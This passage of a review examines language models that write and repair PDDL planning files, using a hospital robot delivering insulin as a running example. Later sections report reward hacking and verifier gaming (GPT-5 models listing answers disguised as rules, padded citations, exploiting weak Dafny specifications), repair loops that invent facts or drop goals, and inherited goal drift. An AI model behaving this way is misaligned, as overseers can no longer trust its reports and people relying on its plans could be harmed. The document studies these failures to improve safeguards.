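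In another example, a cake recipe stated three ordering rules, and the best schedule took 53 minutes. GPT-5-mini's PDDL file also made the baking step wait until the oven was hot and the pans were greased, so the planner returned a 62-minute schedule. The benchmark counts this as an error because the request did not contain those two conditions, although most cooks would want both. Neither the planner nor the validator could show that the language model had added these common-sense conditions to the specification. Because the benchmark's dependencies are random, it cannot distinguish a helpful addition from a harmful one.

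A further experiment suggests a practical remedy, which is to give the language model less formal text to keep consistent, so that it can drop fewer links. Zhang and colleagues had the language models write only a plain list of actions, durations and dependencies, which an ordinary program then converted into PDDL. On a subset of the tasks, this raised the share of correct plans from 0.1% to 79.3%. The conversion also introduced errors, since only 83.9% of plans were correct even when the list was perfect.

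### Invented facts and impossible goals

*Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents PDDLego+, a system that updates its planning files as a robot explores a building it has not fully seen. The language model writes the domain model and the problem file from what the robot has seen so far, and chooses an intermediate goal such as opening a cupboard. The planner finds a plan, and a simulator executes it. If the planner fails, the language model revises the files. If an action fails, the simulator resets the scene and the language model revises the files.

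With OpenAI's o3-mini, PDDLego+ succeeded in 86% of trials in a navigation game and 38% in a simulated household. When the model chose actions directly, it succeeded in 52% and 5%. An earlier version that did not revise the specification files succeeded in 49% and 3%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the revisions.

Gong and colleagues examined 27 unresolved errors from failed household trials. About a third were syntax or type errors, and another third were wrong preconditions or effects. The rest were in the problem file. In one, the language model had written that a wine bottle was in a cabinet, although the robot had never seen one. The planner found a plan to fetch the bottle, and the error surfaced only when the plan failed in the simulator. In other cases the goal was impossible, or the file no longer contained a room the robot had already visited, so it kept rediscovering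 the same area.

Successful trials can also produce faulty domain models. The researchers tested whether other models could reuse ten domain models from successful runs of the navigation game. Only three were complete. Five lacked a parameter in the action for opening a door, and two lacked a condition about closed doors. These faults had not mattered on the original route. A hospital could use a faulty domain model for months before a delivery exposed the error.

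The simulator gave PDDLego+ evidence from outside the language model's own files, which a planner cannot provide. It also reset the scene after every failed plan, which a hospital can't do once insulin has spoiled on a warm trolley.

### Translating compared with solving

Amonkar and colleagues tested whether translation helps at all. Six language models attempted the calendar, trip and meeting tasks from the Natural Plan benchmark, plus a set of logic puzzles. They either answered directly or wrote code, in one version ordinary Python and in another a program for the solver Z3. Direct answers did better in most of the 24 combinations of model and task. (The abstract counts 15, while the figures in the body add up to 16.)

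When a program crashed or found no plan, the language model could revise it up to five times. In a closer look at two models on the trip and meeting tasks, revision removed most of these failures but didn't fix wrong plans, because they didn't trigger a revision. In a sample of programs checked by hand, 95% of Qwen3's semantic errors were wrongly defined constraints. For example, a program might end the hours available for meetings at 16:00 instead of 18:00, and the solver would enforce the wrong hours.

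Differences in the translation tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict the success of CP-SAT. Zhang and colleagues' requests listed numbered steps and stated each ordering rule, so the language model mostly had to copy them into a list. In Amonkar and colleagues' tests, it had to interpret travel times and availability and write a working program around them. Accuracy also fell as problems grew. In 10 of the 12 combinations examined, models writing Python solved problems in the fifth with the most constraints less than half as often as those in the fifth with the fewest. Nurses' requests will rarely arrive as numbered steps, so the hospital should expect translation tasks closer to those in Amonkar and colleagues' harder tests.

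### What "no plan found" rewards

Most of these systems revise a translation only when the planner fails, and they stop at the first file it can solve. The user needs a file that describes the task faithfully, but the systems don't check for that. If the task is impossible, the planner can't solve any faithful file, so every file it does solve misdescribes the task.

The message "no plan found" does not indicate what to change. Adding a missing true fact ends the loop, but so does inventing a fact, deleting a precondition or weakening the goal. In dispute A, the language model could add "corridor clear" to the initial facts, and the planner would find a route even if a hospital bed was blocking the corridor.

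*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind with more detailed feedback. In its example, a delivery problem omits a connection between two places, so the truck cannot move. The planner's report helps locate the gap, and the language model adds the connection. This repair is right if the request mentioned the connection, but it makes the file solvable even if there is no road between the two places.

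They tested the loop on 1,000 problems. With the small model Qwen3-8B, already trained on the task, repair raised the share of readable files that the planner could solve from 77.2% to 78.9%. Agreement with reference plans rose from 77.0% to 79.7%. The overlap between the facts in the generated and reference files fell slightly, from 81.2% to 80.8%. Repair helped slightly overall, and the small fall in overlap may be chance. But the benchmark includes only solvable problems, so it could not measure how often the loop would turn an impossible task into a possible one.

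Some prompts explicitly favour solvable files. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) instructs a language model judging translations to prefer an executable interpretation "unless the natural language clearly rules it out". *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a revision prompt with a warning that the problem may not be solvable and a request for a "tangible subgoal" or for what is missing. An intermediate goal is sensible for a robot that is still exploring, but if the system then reports success without checking the original request, the user will believe the robot has done something it has not.

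*Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that flags any goal condition that no action can bring about. The program then suggests removing the condition if it is unnecessary, adding it to an action's effects, or creating a new action. The first suggestion would be dangerous in dispute B. Suppose the language model had correctly written the goal as "insulin on the ward and cold". Insulin leaves the pharmacy cold and no modelled action cools anything, so the program would flag "cold" as an error. Deleting it would clear the error but also remove the only condition about temperature.

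A safer loop would accept "this task has no solution" as a result. It could also require the language model to cite the words in the request, or the camera reading, that support each fact it adds. Neither change guarantees a faithful file, but both make it harder for the model to get a plan by inventing a clear corridor.

### Checking the file for consistency

The rest of Smirnov and colleagues' program checks the files for internal contradictions while GPT-4 is still writing them. The most common fault, at 37% of errors, was using an object of the wrong type. The researchers ran the program five times on each of five domains. Every run led to a plan in the three simplest domains, but only one of the five did in the hardest, which involves changing a tyre. They say they did not try to check whether the files meant the right thing.

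One of their measurements could still help with that. In the pizza and delivery domains, the plans used only about half of the actions that GPT-4 had written. The researchers attribute this to missing dependencies, which let the planner reach the goal without doing everything the task required. An unused action is sometimes harmless, since a delivery by road doesn't need an aeroplane, but a person should check the file if a plan for making pizza never uses the oven.

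### Comparing several translations

A system can also translate the same request more than once and compare the results. *SymDiag* (2026) produces two formal versions of each reasoning step and flags steps where the versions are incompatible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* proposes using a model checker, a program that explores possible courses of events, to search for a case that satisfies one translation and violates the other. Such a case would show exactly where the two differ in meaning.

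Amazon's cloud company AWS sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that works partly this way. It compares statements in a chatbot's replies, not robot plans, with written rules such as a company's leave policy. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, several language models translate each statement into logic. A course page by the training site DevPath, *automated reasoning checks*, explains that the models work independently and that their level of agreement determines a confidence score. The customer can set a threshold for this score.

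If a statement has several valid interpretations, the tool can report the ambiguity instead of choosing one. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding* specifies that this report contains the competing interpretations and up to two scenarios showing how they differ. A nurse could use such a report without knowing any logic. If one translation of "bring the insulin to the ward" has the delivery end at the ward's entrance and another at the patient's bed, a scenario would make the difference obvious.

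AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" in the title of its 2025 launch announcement, but the figure is the company's own. Comparing translations can catch random slips and visible ambiguity, but not mistakes that all the translations share. Like repeated verdicts from one critic, the translations are unlikely to err independently, especially if the request is vague or the translators learned from similar text. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that vague descriptions of the variables can lead to the wrong variables, and every translator reads the same descriptions. In dispute B, the request never mentions temperature, so five translators could all omit it and agree on "insulin on the ward".

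### Translating back into plain language

Another check is to turn the formal file back into ordinary language and compare the result with the request. *FOL-Proof* (2026) lists several systems that do this, including VeriTrans, which accepts a translation only if the two texts are similar enough. The method should catch a goal that names the wrong medicine or leaves out a destination.

However, sentences that share most of their words can differ greatly in meaning, as with "put the insulin in the refrigerator" and "do not put the insulin in the refrigerator". A language model is also likely to rely on the names in a file, which the planner does not interpret. If the file contains a condition called "keep-cold" that no action uses, the model may write "the robot keeps the insulin cold", although the condition has no effect on the plan. Translating the resulting plan as well would help, because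 a reader would then see that the robot stops beside a radiator.

Back-translation can only compare the file with the request, so it can't detect a requirement, such as refrigeration, that the request left out.

### What a person can check

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a circularity in all attempts to automate this check. To prove that a new specification is right, a program needs another specification already known to be right. In a new domain nobody has one, so at some point a person has to compare the new specification with the world. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (2024), another survey, describes a 2023 system that added such a step, in which people looked for faults in the PDDL the language model had written.

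Smirnov and colleagues report that correcting a sample of generated files by hand took a few minutes per file, compared with hours to write one from scratch. But it is easier to correct a file until it runs than to notice that a condition is missing. A reviewer who knows PDDL but not the ward might approve a goal that omits refrigeration. A pharmacist would know about refrigeration but might not be able to read the file.

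The hospital could show the pharmacist the plain-language version of the goal together with a few plans that the file allows, including the delivery to the trolley. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which applies a similar pipeline to computer programs, also has users review the generated material and report where it misdescribes the program. It warns against calling the result end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally proved the translations correct.

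## Letting the language model correct the domain model

A hospital can also keep the engineer's domain model and let the language model edit it when something goes wrong. The planner then searches again. In dispute A, the language model would change the rule about driving instead of overruling the planner's report that no plan exists, and the planner would then find the route past the cup itself.

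The planner still has final authority over the plan, but the language model's edit to the domain model determines which plans the planner can find. An edit also lasts longer than an override. An override gets the robot past one cup, while a change to the "drive" action applies to every corridor from then on.

### Learning from a failed action

Chen and colleagues, whose robot poured milk into a sandwich, built the Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner to fill such gaps. It uses GPT-4 and works like this:

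1. The planner finds a plan, and the robot follows it until an action goes wrong.
2. The language model receives the task, the actions so far, the failed action and a short description of what happened, in this case the spilled milk.
3. It lists possible causes. One is that the robot should have poured into a container, and another is that the robot may not have noticed the sandwich.
4. Starting with the first cause, it writes a precondition in plain English: the target of pouring must be a container.
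5. It judges whether the domain model's existing terms can express this, then translates it into PDDL, adding a term such as "is-container" if necessary. The system gives the new term a value for each object by copying the most similar property in the environment, in this case "can contain liquid".
6. The planner searches again. If it finds no plan, the language model picks another object from the surroundings, such as a cup.
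7. The robot tries the new plan. If the same error happens again, the system drops the edit and tries the next cause. If a different error happens, it keeps the edit and returns to step 2.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on nine incomplete kitchen models, seven missing one crucial precondition and two missing two. The robot completed 42 of 45 runs, five on each model. It succeeded every time at heating a sandwich, which takes 10 steps, and in 85% of runs at heating milk, which takes 13. Three methods in which GPT-4 planned without a formal planner succeeded in at most 20% of runs on either task, although one matched the system on two much shorter tasks. In the system's three failed runs, the language model wrote a suitable condition in English but wrongly judged that the existing terms could express it.

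The tests were easier than working in a real kitchen would be. A simulator supplied the true value of every property, and GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of failures from information that included the unmet condition. Those descriptions may have made the answer easier to find than a camera image would. The system also assumes that the effects listed for every action are complete.

The system requires only that the robot finish the task after an edit, so it can keep an edit that is too broad. For example, a precondition that allows pouring only into containers also rules out pouring syrup over a pancake. The system would not undo that mistake, because it adds preconditions, terms and objects but never removes a precondition.

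Correcting the domain model after an action fails can't settle dispute A, where a precondition is too strict, because the planner finds no plan and so no action ever fails. It suits dispute B better, since someone could report the spoiled insulin and the language model could add a condition about cold storage. But the hospital would have to lose a dose first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people can learn from a manual without making the mistake themselves.

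### Generated preconditions and missing actions

*Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (Bachner and Gamliel, 2025) describes a system that consults a language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, before the robot moves. The system runs a classical planner first, and the planner's result determines what the model does next.

If the planner finds no plan, the language model looks for gaps in the domain model. Bachner and Gamliel deleted the action that starts a microwave, which made it impossible to heat a bowl of soup. The language model identified the missing action and the fact it should make true. In their design, the system adds such an action, runs the planner again and stores the fix to reuse whenever the same problem returns.

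If the planner does find a plan, the language model reviews it for common sense. When a robot had to fetch and open a beer, the planner's seven-step plan left the fridge open, and the language model added a step to close it. The published algorithm stores and returns the rewritten plan without checking it again. The language model therefore has final authority over plans the planner finds, but when the planner fails to find one, the eventual plan still has to come from the planner.

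Bachner and Gamliel also tried adding "fridge closed" to the planning problem as a soft goal, which earns a small reward if met but is not required. The planner then chose the eight-step plan by itself. This is a better use of the language model's suggestion, because the preference is written where a person can read it and the planner still checks every step.

Bachner and Gamliel also used generated preconditions to speed up planning. In a puzzle about finding the cube with a hidden dot, standard search methods took 50 to 55 seconds. They say that planners became much faster after they added five preconditions proposed by the language model, including one against putting the wrong cube on the target platform. A robot can physically put the wrong cube there, so this precondition describes what the robot should do, not what it can do. PDDL uses the same syntax for both kinds of precondition.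 A person or language model repairing the file later may be unable to identify which preconditions are safe to delete.

The abstract claims that the method produces more valid plans and has a higher success rate than planning without the language model, but the paper's evidence is a handful of single demonstrations, with no success rates for either method.

### The domain repair problem

These systems evaluate an edit by whether it solves the problem at hand. Domain repair researchers use a stricter standard, requiring the edited domain model to give the right result on a whole set of test plans.

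Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, define one edit as a choice of four things: an action, a predicate, a part of the action, and whether to add or remove the predicate there. The part can be the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts that must not hold, the facts the action adds or the facts it deletes. The tests are of two kinds:

- A plan that must work has to be executable and reach its goal.
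- A plan that must fail comes with a step number *i*. Every step before *i* has to be executable, and step *i* has to be the first that is not.

A set of edits solves the problem if every test gives the required result with those edits in place. Recording the number of the step that should fail in a must-fail test prevents a repair from passing the test by breaking an earlier, harmless step. In robotics this number is often available, because the robot's motion software can report which action it could not perform.

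An edit can use only predicates that the domain model already has, and it cannot give an action new parameters. Such an edit could not have fixed the milk example, because the domain model had no predicate for "container".

### Finding a smallest set of edits

A symbolic repairer solves this problem by logic alone. The one that Lin and colleagues built works as follows:

1. It runs all the tests on the current domain model.
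2. For each test with the wrong result, it lists every edit that could help. Any solution must include at least one edit from that list, which is called a conflict.
3. It finds a smallest set of edits that includes at least one from every conflict, known as a minimum hitting set.
4. It applies these edits to the original domain model and runs the tests again. If any still gives the wrong result, it adds new conflicts and returns to step 3. Some of these are conditional, such as "if you make edit X, you must also make Y or Z".
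5. It stops when every test gives the required result.

If one test needs edit A or B and another needs B or C, the program tries B alone. Every solution has to satisfy all the conflicts, so no set of edits smaller than the final one can pass the tests. Lin and colleagues prefer small repairs because these preserve as much of the engineer's work as possible. The program ignores the names of actions and predicates, and if several repairs are equally small, it returns an arbitrary one. If no repair exists, the program never stops.

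To test the program, Lin and colleagues damaged 15 domains from planning competitions. In each, they chose a fifth of the actions at random and loosened them, for example by deleting a precondition. They then randomly chose a fifth again and tightened those. Each test plan worked in either the original or the damaged version, but not both.

Averaged over the 15 domains, the program corrected 44% of the errors when it had both kinds of test and 26% when it had only plans that must work. The corrected domain models passed every test in both cases, so a domain model can pass all its tests and still contain most of its original errors.

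Three handmade examples show why must-fail tests matter. In one, Lin and colleagues deleted "clear" from the preconditions of three Blocks World actions. The program corrected none of these errors when given only must-work plans, but corrected all of them when also given must-fail plans. Deleting a precondition never stops a working plan from working, so successful plans can't reveal the mistake.

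### One edit or two in the corridor

Dispute A can be written as a repair problem. Suppose the hospital's domain model already has a predicate "person-in" for places where somebody is standing. The must-work test is the delivery past the paper cup, in which the robot picks up the insulin and then drives into the corridor. These are two possible repairs to the precondition of "drive":

```
One edit:   (and (at ?r ?from)
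                 (connected ?from ?to))

Two edits:  (and (at ?r ?from)
                 (connected ?from ?to)
                 (not (person-in ?to)))
```

The first correction deletes "clear". The second also requires that nobody is in the place the robot is about to enter. Both make the delivery work, so a rule that minimizes edits selects the first, and the robot may then drive into any corridor, whatever is in it.

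A must-fail test with a person in the corridor exposes this repair:

| In the corridor | Required result | Original | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper cup | Works | Fails at step 2 | Works | Works |
| Person | Fails at step 2 | Fails at step 2 | Works | Fails at step 2 |
| Hospital bed | Fails at step 2 | Fails at step 2 | Works | Works |

With the first two tests, the smallest repair is the one with two edits. But the hospital could easily lack the second test. Lin and colleagues define must-fail plans as ones that the flawed domain model accepts but that fail in the real world. The original model already rejects driving towards a person, so a hospital that collects only its model's past mistakes will not have that test. The hospital also needs tests of what the old model got right, which software engineers call regression tests.

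The bed is a harder case. If the domain model has no terms for cups or beds, the first and third tests start from the same facts, with the corridor not clear and nobody in it. The same plan would have to both work and fail, so the symbolic repairer would run forever. Someone has to add a term that distinguishes a cup from a bed. A language model could suggest one, but the camera program would also have to recognise beds.

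A must-fail test also covers only one plan, and other plans may lead to the same dangerous situation. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) instead looks for the fewest changes to actions that make the situation unreachable by any plan. A change can add a precondition, remove a fact that an action adds, or make an action delete another fact. Counting changes has the same weakness as before, because keeping the robot out of the corridor altogether may take no more changes than keeping it out only when someone is there. The hospital would therefore still need must-work tests.

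### Comparing symbolic repair with language models

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, August 2026) compared the symbolic repairer with 15 language models on 12 of the damaged domains. It left out older versions of two domains, and a third domain whose names are deliberately misleading. One prompt contained only the damaged domain model and asked for repairs that fitted the apparent meaning of the names. The other added the test plans. The study scored the language models' edits without first using a program to correct them.

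They used two measures. Let *G* be the set of edits that would restore the original domain model and *P* the set that a method proposes. Precision is the share of proposed edits that are in *G*, recall is the share of *G* that the method proposes, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The other measure is the test pass rate, the share of test plans that give the required result. Suppose the two-edit repair is right for the corridor, but a method proposes only deleting "clear". Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. If only one of the hospital's 20 tests involves a person, the method fails only that test and its pass rate is 95%. The robot may now drive into people, but neither the F1 nor the pass rate shows this.

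The table gives the averages over the 12 domains for the symbolic repairer, the oldest language model, and the two strongest language models, which ran with extra reasoning effort.

| Method | Saw the tests | F1 | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic repairer | Yes | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| GLM 5.2 | No | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| GLM 5.2 | Yes | 0.82 | 0.85 |
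| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The symbolic repairer passes every test because it doesn't stop until it does. Its precision was 0.69 and its recall 0.41, so it missed more than half of the edits that would have restored the original domain model. Its F1 is low partly because a small repair is often enough to pass the tests. A different set of edits also earns no credit under F1, even if it has the same effect on every plan.

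GLM 5.2 came much closer to the original domain models without seeing any tests, because it could use the names. A language model can infer that picking up a block requires an empty hand, while the symbolic repairer treats "handempty" as just a label. With default settings and no tests, the best F1 rose from 0.53 among models released in 2025 to 0.85 among those released in 2026.

Some of this may be memorization, since the competition domains are public and the originals could have been in the language models' training data. Each domain also had only one run.

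Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher conclude that the language models are not reliable enough to repair domain models alone, because a correct repair has to pass every test. They point to a card-game domain called Thoughtful, where GLM 5.2 without the tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro with them each had a pass rate of 0.06, or one of the 17 test plans. The domain's must-work plans average 135 steps, and a single wrong precondition on a common action is enough to break them all.

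For DeepSeek's pass rate to average 0.92 overall, it must have averaged at least 0.99 across the 11 domains other than Thoughtful. DeepSeek therefore seems to have passed nearly every test in those domains and failed almost completely in Thoughtful.

A program can easily catch that kind of failure by running the tests on every proposed repair and rejecting any that fail, so a hospital would not have to rely on the 0.92. A repair that passes all the tests and is still wrong is more dangerous, and the symbolic repairer's recall shows how common such repairs can be.

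### Sound edits and reasonable edits

In an early study, *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) drew a similar distinction. They called an edit sound if it made an impossible problem solvable or a given plan executable. A sound edit was also reasonable if it could plausibly happen in the real world. In a travel problem, starting a bus service between neighbouring cities was reasonable, but starting one between distant cities was not. It was also reasonable to move a chair out of a cleaning robot's way, but not a wall.

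The researchers took solvable problems from five domains and removed one to four facts from each initial state. When GPT-4 had to make the problem solvable, its edits were sound in 399 of 564 cases, and 136 of those were reasonable. When it had to make a given plan executable, its edits were sound in 493 of 563 cases, and 264 of those were reasonable. Having a specific plan probably helped because it showed which facts were missing.

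Soundness rules out little, as one of their travel problems shows. A search program listed 20 sound edits that would let a traveller reach a certain city. Only two meet the researchers' standard of linking neighbouring cities. Two others put the traveller in a different city at the start.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and these edits changed only the list of initial facts, not the actions. The study is still relevant to dispute A, where adding "corridor clear" to the list is a sound edit that could mean two things. Caglar and colleagues distinguish correcting a mistaken description from changing the world, and their prompts concerned changing the world. The edit is reasonable if the hospital treats it as a request for someone to pick up the cup. If the system treats it as a correction, the robot sets off with a false description of the corridor.

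### Combining the two methods

Because language models are better than symbolic programs at judging which edits make sense, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose that a language model rank or filter possible edits while a symbolic program guarantees that the final set passes every test. They had not built such a system. Lutalo and Bercher, in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, combine the two methods for a related kind of domain model, which describes how large tasks break down into smaller ones. To guide the repair of missing actions, they use a plan that must be valid.

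In 2023, Caglar and colleagues tested a combination in which GPT-4 ranked up to 20 edits and a search program looked for a sound repair that used the highest-ranked ones. The combination produced 56 reasonable repairs for impossible problems, compared with 136 from GPT-4 alone, and 278 for given plans, compared with 264. Every repair it returned was sound, but it often returned none, because the search reached its limits or the 20 edits were not enough. They suggest a simpler combination, in which the language model proposes a repair and a validator checks it.

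In the corridor example, ranking would help only if it could outweigh the number of edits, because a language model choosing among only the smallest repairs would never be offered the two-edit one. Asking the language model for missing tests might be more useful. A language model could easily suggest "The robot must not enter a corridor where a person is standing", and a nurse could approve it without reading PDDL. The symbolic repairer would then find the second edit itself.

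A person can also review the repairs. Lin, Grastien and Bercher's 2023 forerunner of the symbolic repairer used only must-work plans. When the engineer ruled out a repair as implausible, the program searched for another. This works best when the person knows the building and there are few proposed edits. Unreviewed edits accumulate and can change the system's goal.

### Keeping several repairs open

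Every method so far ends with one repaired domain model, even if others fit the evidence just as well. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, October 2026) proposes keeping all the repairs that fit and using them together to decide what to do.

The test used 24 simulated devices, each with two stages. Each stage has a hidden rule that determines which settings of four switches it accepts, and the controller starts with a wrong version of that rule and six observations. GPT-6 Astra wrote one repair for each of the 48 rules. Every repair fitted the observations, but only 16 were fully correct.

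The controller gave half the weight to the language model's repair and spread the other half evenly over all the simple rules that fitted. The chance that a stage accepts setting *q* is then the total weight of the rules that accept it:

*p*(*q*) = Σ *w*(*h*) *h*(*q*),

where *w*(*h*) is the weight of rule *h*, and *h*(*q*) is 1 if that rule accepts *q* and 0 if not. The controller compares the expected cost of each available route with a backup that always works but costs 8. Whenever an observation contradicts a rule, the controller discards that rule.

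Over 1,536 decisions, keeping the alternatives cost 2.14% less than committing to the language model's repair. It cost less on eight devices, more on nine and the same on seven.

A larger effect appeared when the controller also learned from its ordinary work. The version that favoured the language model's repair had a cost of 8,500, compared with 7,960 for a version that gave every fitting rule equal weight. The first version used the backup on 741 jobs, compared with 571 for the second, so it made fewer observations. It found errors in 16 of the language model's 32 wrong repairs, while the equal-weight version found errors in 30. Favouring a wrong repair too strongly made the controller less likely to try the actions that would have disproved it. However, the devices were small and artificial, and some of the other differences in the study depended on only a few of them.

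In the corridor, the hospital could keep both the one-edit and the two-edit repair. They agree that the robot may drive past the cup, so it can deliver the insulin at once. They disagree only when a person is in the way. If each repair has half the weight, driving costs 1 and having a nurse fetch the insulin costs 8, a one-stage version of Hwang and Won's rule puts the expected cost of trying to drive at

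1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5.

That is less than 8, so the robot would drive towards the person. The calculation counts only the effort wasted in a failed attempt. Adding a penalty of more than 6 for a collision would make the robot choose the nurse instead. It would then never learn by trial which repair was right, so someone at the hospital would have to decide.

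## How each rule can change the goal without notice

Deleting "clear" from the rule for driving doesn't change the goal in the problem file, which is still to have insulin on the ward. But the robot, which used to stop in front of people, will now drive towards them. The hospital has lost a constraint it cared about, and someone who checked only the goal wouldn't notice.

To describe such losses, we have to separate what the responsible people want, what the written specification requires, and what the whole system pursues. The system's actual objective shows in which plans it will carry out and which of those it prefers. In dispute B, the hospital wants usable insulin on the ward, but the specification requires only insulin on the ward. Whether the system favours the trolley or the refrigerator depends on all its components together.

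Silent objective drift occurs when the goal or constraints the robot actually pursues change and no responsible person has seen or approved the change. An incomplete specification is a different fault because it is present from the start. Drift can occur without any edit to the specified goal or the domain model, since a new language model or a rescaled score can change the robot's choices.

### Omissions that become policy

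Before the hospital had a robot, a porter carried the insulin and put it in the refrigerator, although no written rule required it. Under a hard veto, only written constraints can stop a plan, so nothing enforces refrigeration once the robot takes over. The porter also walked round paper cups, but the hospital now has, in effect, a policy against delivering medicine past litter. Nobody at the hospital decided to make either change.

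One missing rule can change many decisions. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studies authorization policies, which are ordered lists of rules that allow or block requests such as a software agent's use of a tool. The policy in the study depends on ten features of a request, which give 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to check them all. Leaving out a single rule changed between 2.3% and 10.1% of the decisions, depending on the rule. The largest change affected about 12,600 decisions.

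The researchers also used the policy without its most influential rule to score explanations of decisions. This scoring program ranked the worse of two explanations higher only 4.2% of the time, so a tester who looked only at its rankings would have found little wrong.

### Finding the gaps in a fixed checker

A validator has the same gaps in every round, so if a language model keeps proposing plans until one passes, the loop will sometimes stop at a plan that passes only because of a gap. Suppose 2% of the proposals are bad but pass anyway. On an easy task where half the proposals are good, about 4% of accepted plans are bad. On a hard task where only 2% of the proposals are good, half of the accepted plans are bad. If no good plan exists, every accepted plan passes only because of a gap. This can happen even if the language model doesn't intend to deceive, because the loop discards plans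 that fail and keeps the first one that passes, whether or not it is good.

Training strengthens the effect when the checker's verdict is the reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains carrying a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains. The paper exposed this shortcut by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, since a real rule still works under the new names and a list does not.

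GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never took the shortcut, while GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with rewards from automatic checkers, took it repeatedly. GPT-5-mini took it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, it was taken 40 times on the ten easiest levels and 458 times on the ten hardest. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the form of a rule, which makes the shortcut harder to spot.

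These model families differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so Helff and colleagues also trained two identical models with different checkers. The model trained with the usual checker increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, while the one trained with the renaming check did not. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it shows that the choice of checker alone can produce the shortcut.

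Arunkumar and colleagues measured the same effect in a small model that learned to cite the reasons for a policy's decisions. One imperfect checker rewarded it for citing enough features to determine the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. After training, the model's average score from this checker was 0.940, but its score under an exact measure had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. It had learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. Training on the exact measure instead raised that score to 0.871. The harm recurred in all ten replication runs, but its size varied and it was clear in only seven.

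Even a checker that makes no errors can lead to this behaviour. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Some specifications were too weak, and others contained a helper function that already computed the answer. The model earned full reward on these without writing the intended algorithm, because the verifier correctly found that each program met its specification.

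The hospital could create the same problem by retraining its language model on plans that the validator approved. Plans for the trolley and the refrigerator can both pass, but the trolley plan has fewer steps and so fewer chances of an error. More trolley plans would therefore pass, and retraining on them would make the language model more likely to propose the trolley, which leaves the insulin warm.

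### When the language model decides

If the language model has final authority, the goal shifts towards what is typical in its training text. This helps in dispute B, because text about insulin usually mentions refrigeration. But suppose the ward keeps insulin in a locked, cooled drawer because visitors can open the refrigerator. Choosing the refrigerator would then break the ward's rule, and the language model's explanation would sound sensible to anyone who did not know about the drawer.

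Some systems give the language model this authority explicitly. In *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model gives every constraint in a problem an importance weight between 0 and 1. It also proposes a factor by which a solver may stretch each limit, where 1 keeps the original limit and a larger factor permits a violation. The solver can apply the stretched limits exactly, but the language model has determined which limits matter.

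The prompt can also change the goal. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, found that all the agents tested drifted more from their assigned goals in long tasks that pressured them to change course. It also found evidence that, as the prompt grows, agents increasingly repeat patterns from earlier in it.

A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), placed newer models in a simulated stock market and told them to maximise profit. They mostly kept to this goal under direct pressure. But when their prompt included the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted the same way. A hospital that upgrades its language model but keeps the old delivery log in the prompt could inherit the old model's habits. Neither study included a formal planner, which could block any drift that breaks a written constraint.

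### Edits to facts, preconditions and goals

In domain repair, how far a change reaches, and whether anybody is likely to discover it, depends on what the language model edits.

| Edit | Example | Tasks affected | What might reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Add "corridor clear" | Usually one | The robot cannot get through |
| Precondition | Delete "clear" from "drive" | All that involve driving | A failed drive, perhaps months later |
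| Goal | Delete "cold" | One, or all that reuse the goal | Nothing during the delivery |

A false fact in the initial state normally lasts only as long as its problem file, unless someone uses that file as a template. An edit to an action's precondition affects every later task. In a building with 60 connections between places, for example, changing a precondition of "drive" affects 60 possible movements in each of those tasks.

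A weakened goal is the hardest change to detect because it never causes an action to fail. The robot puts the insulin on the trolley, and the validator confirms that the robot has reached the weakened goal. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* permits this kind of edit because its repair prompt invites the language model to substitute "a tangible subgoal". The language model can also weaken the goal without rewording it, by changing an action's effects. If it adds "cold" to the effects of putting insulin down, the validator will count the insulin as cold wherever the robot puts it.

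Supply-chain planning provides some evidence of how often repairs go wrong. *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tested language models on optimisation models that had no solution because the researchers had planted an error. The language model could inspect the conflicting constraints, then change, relax or drop them until the solver found a solution. Relaxing a capacity limit, for example, could let one stage of the supply chain order ten times what it can physically handle.

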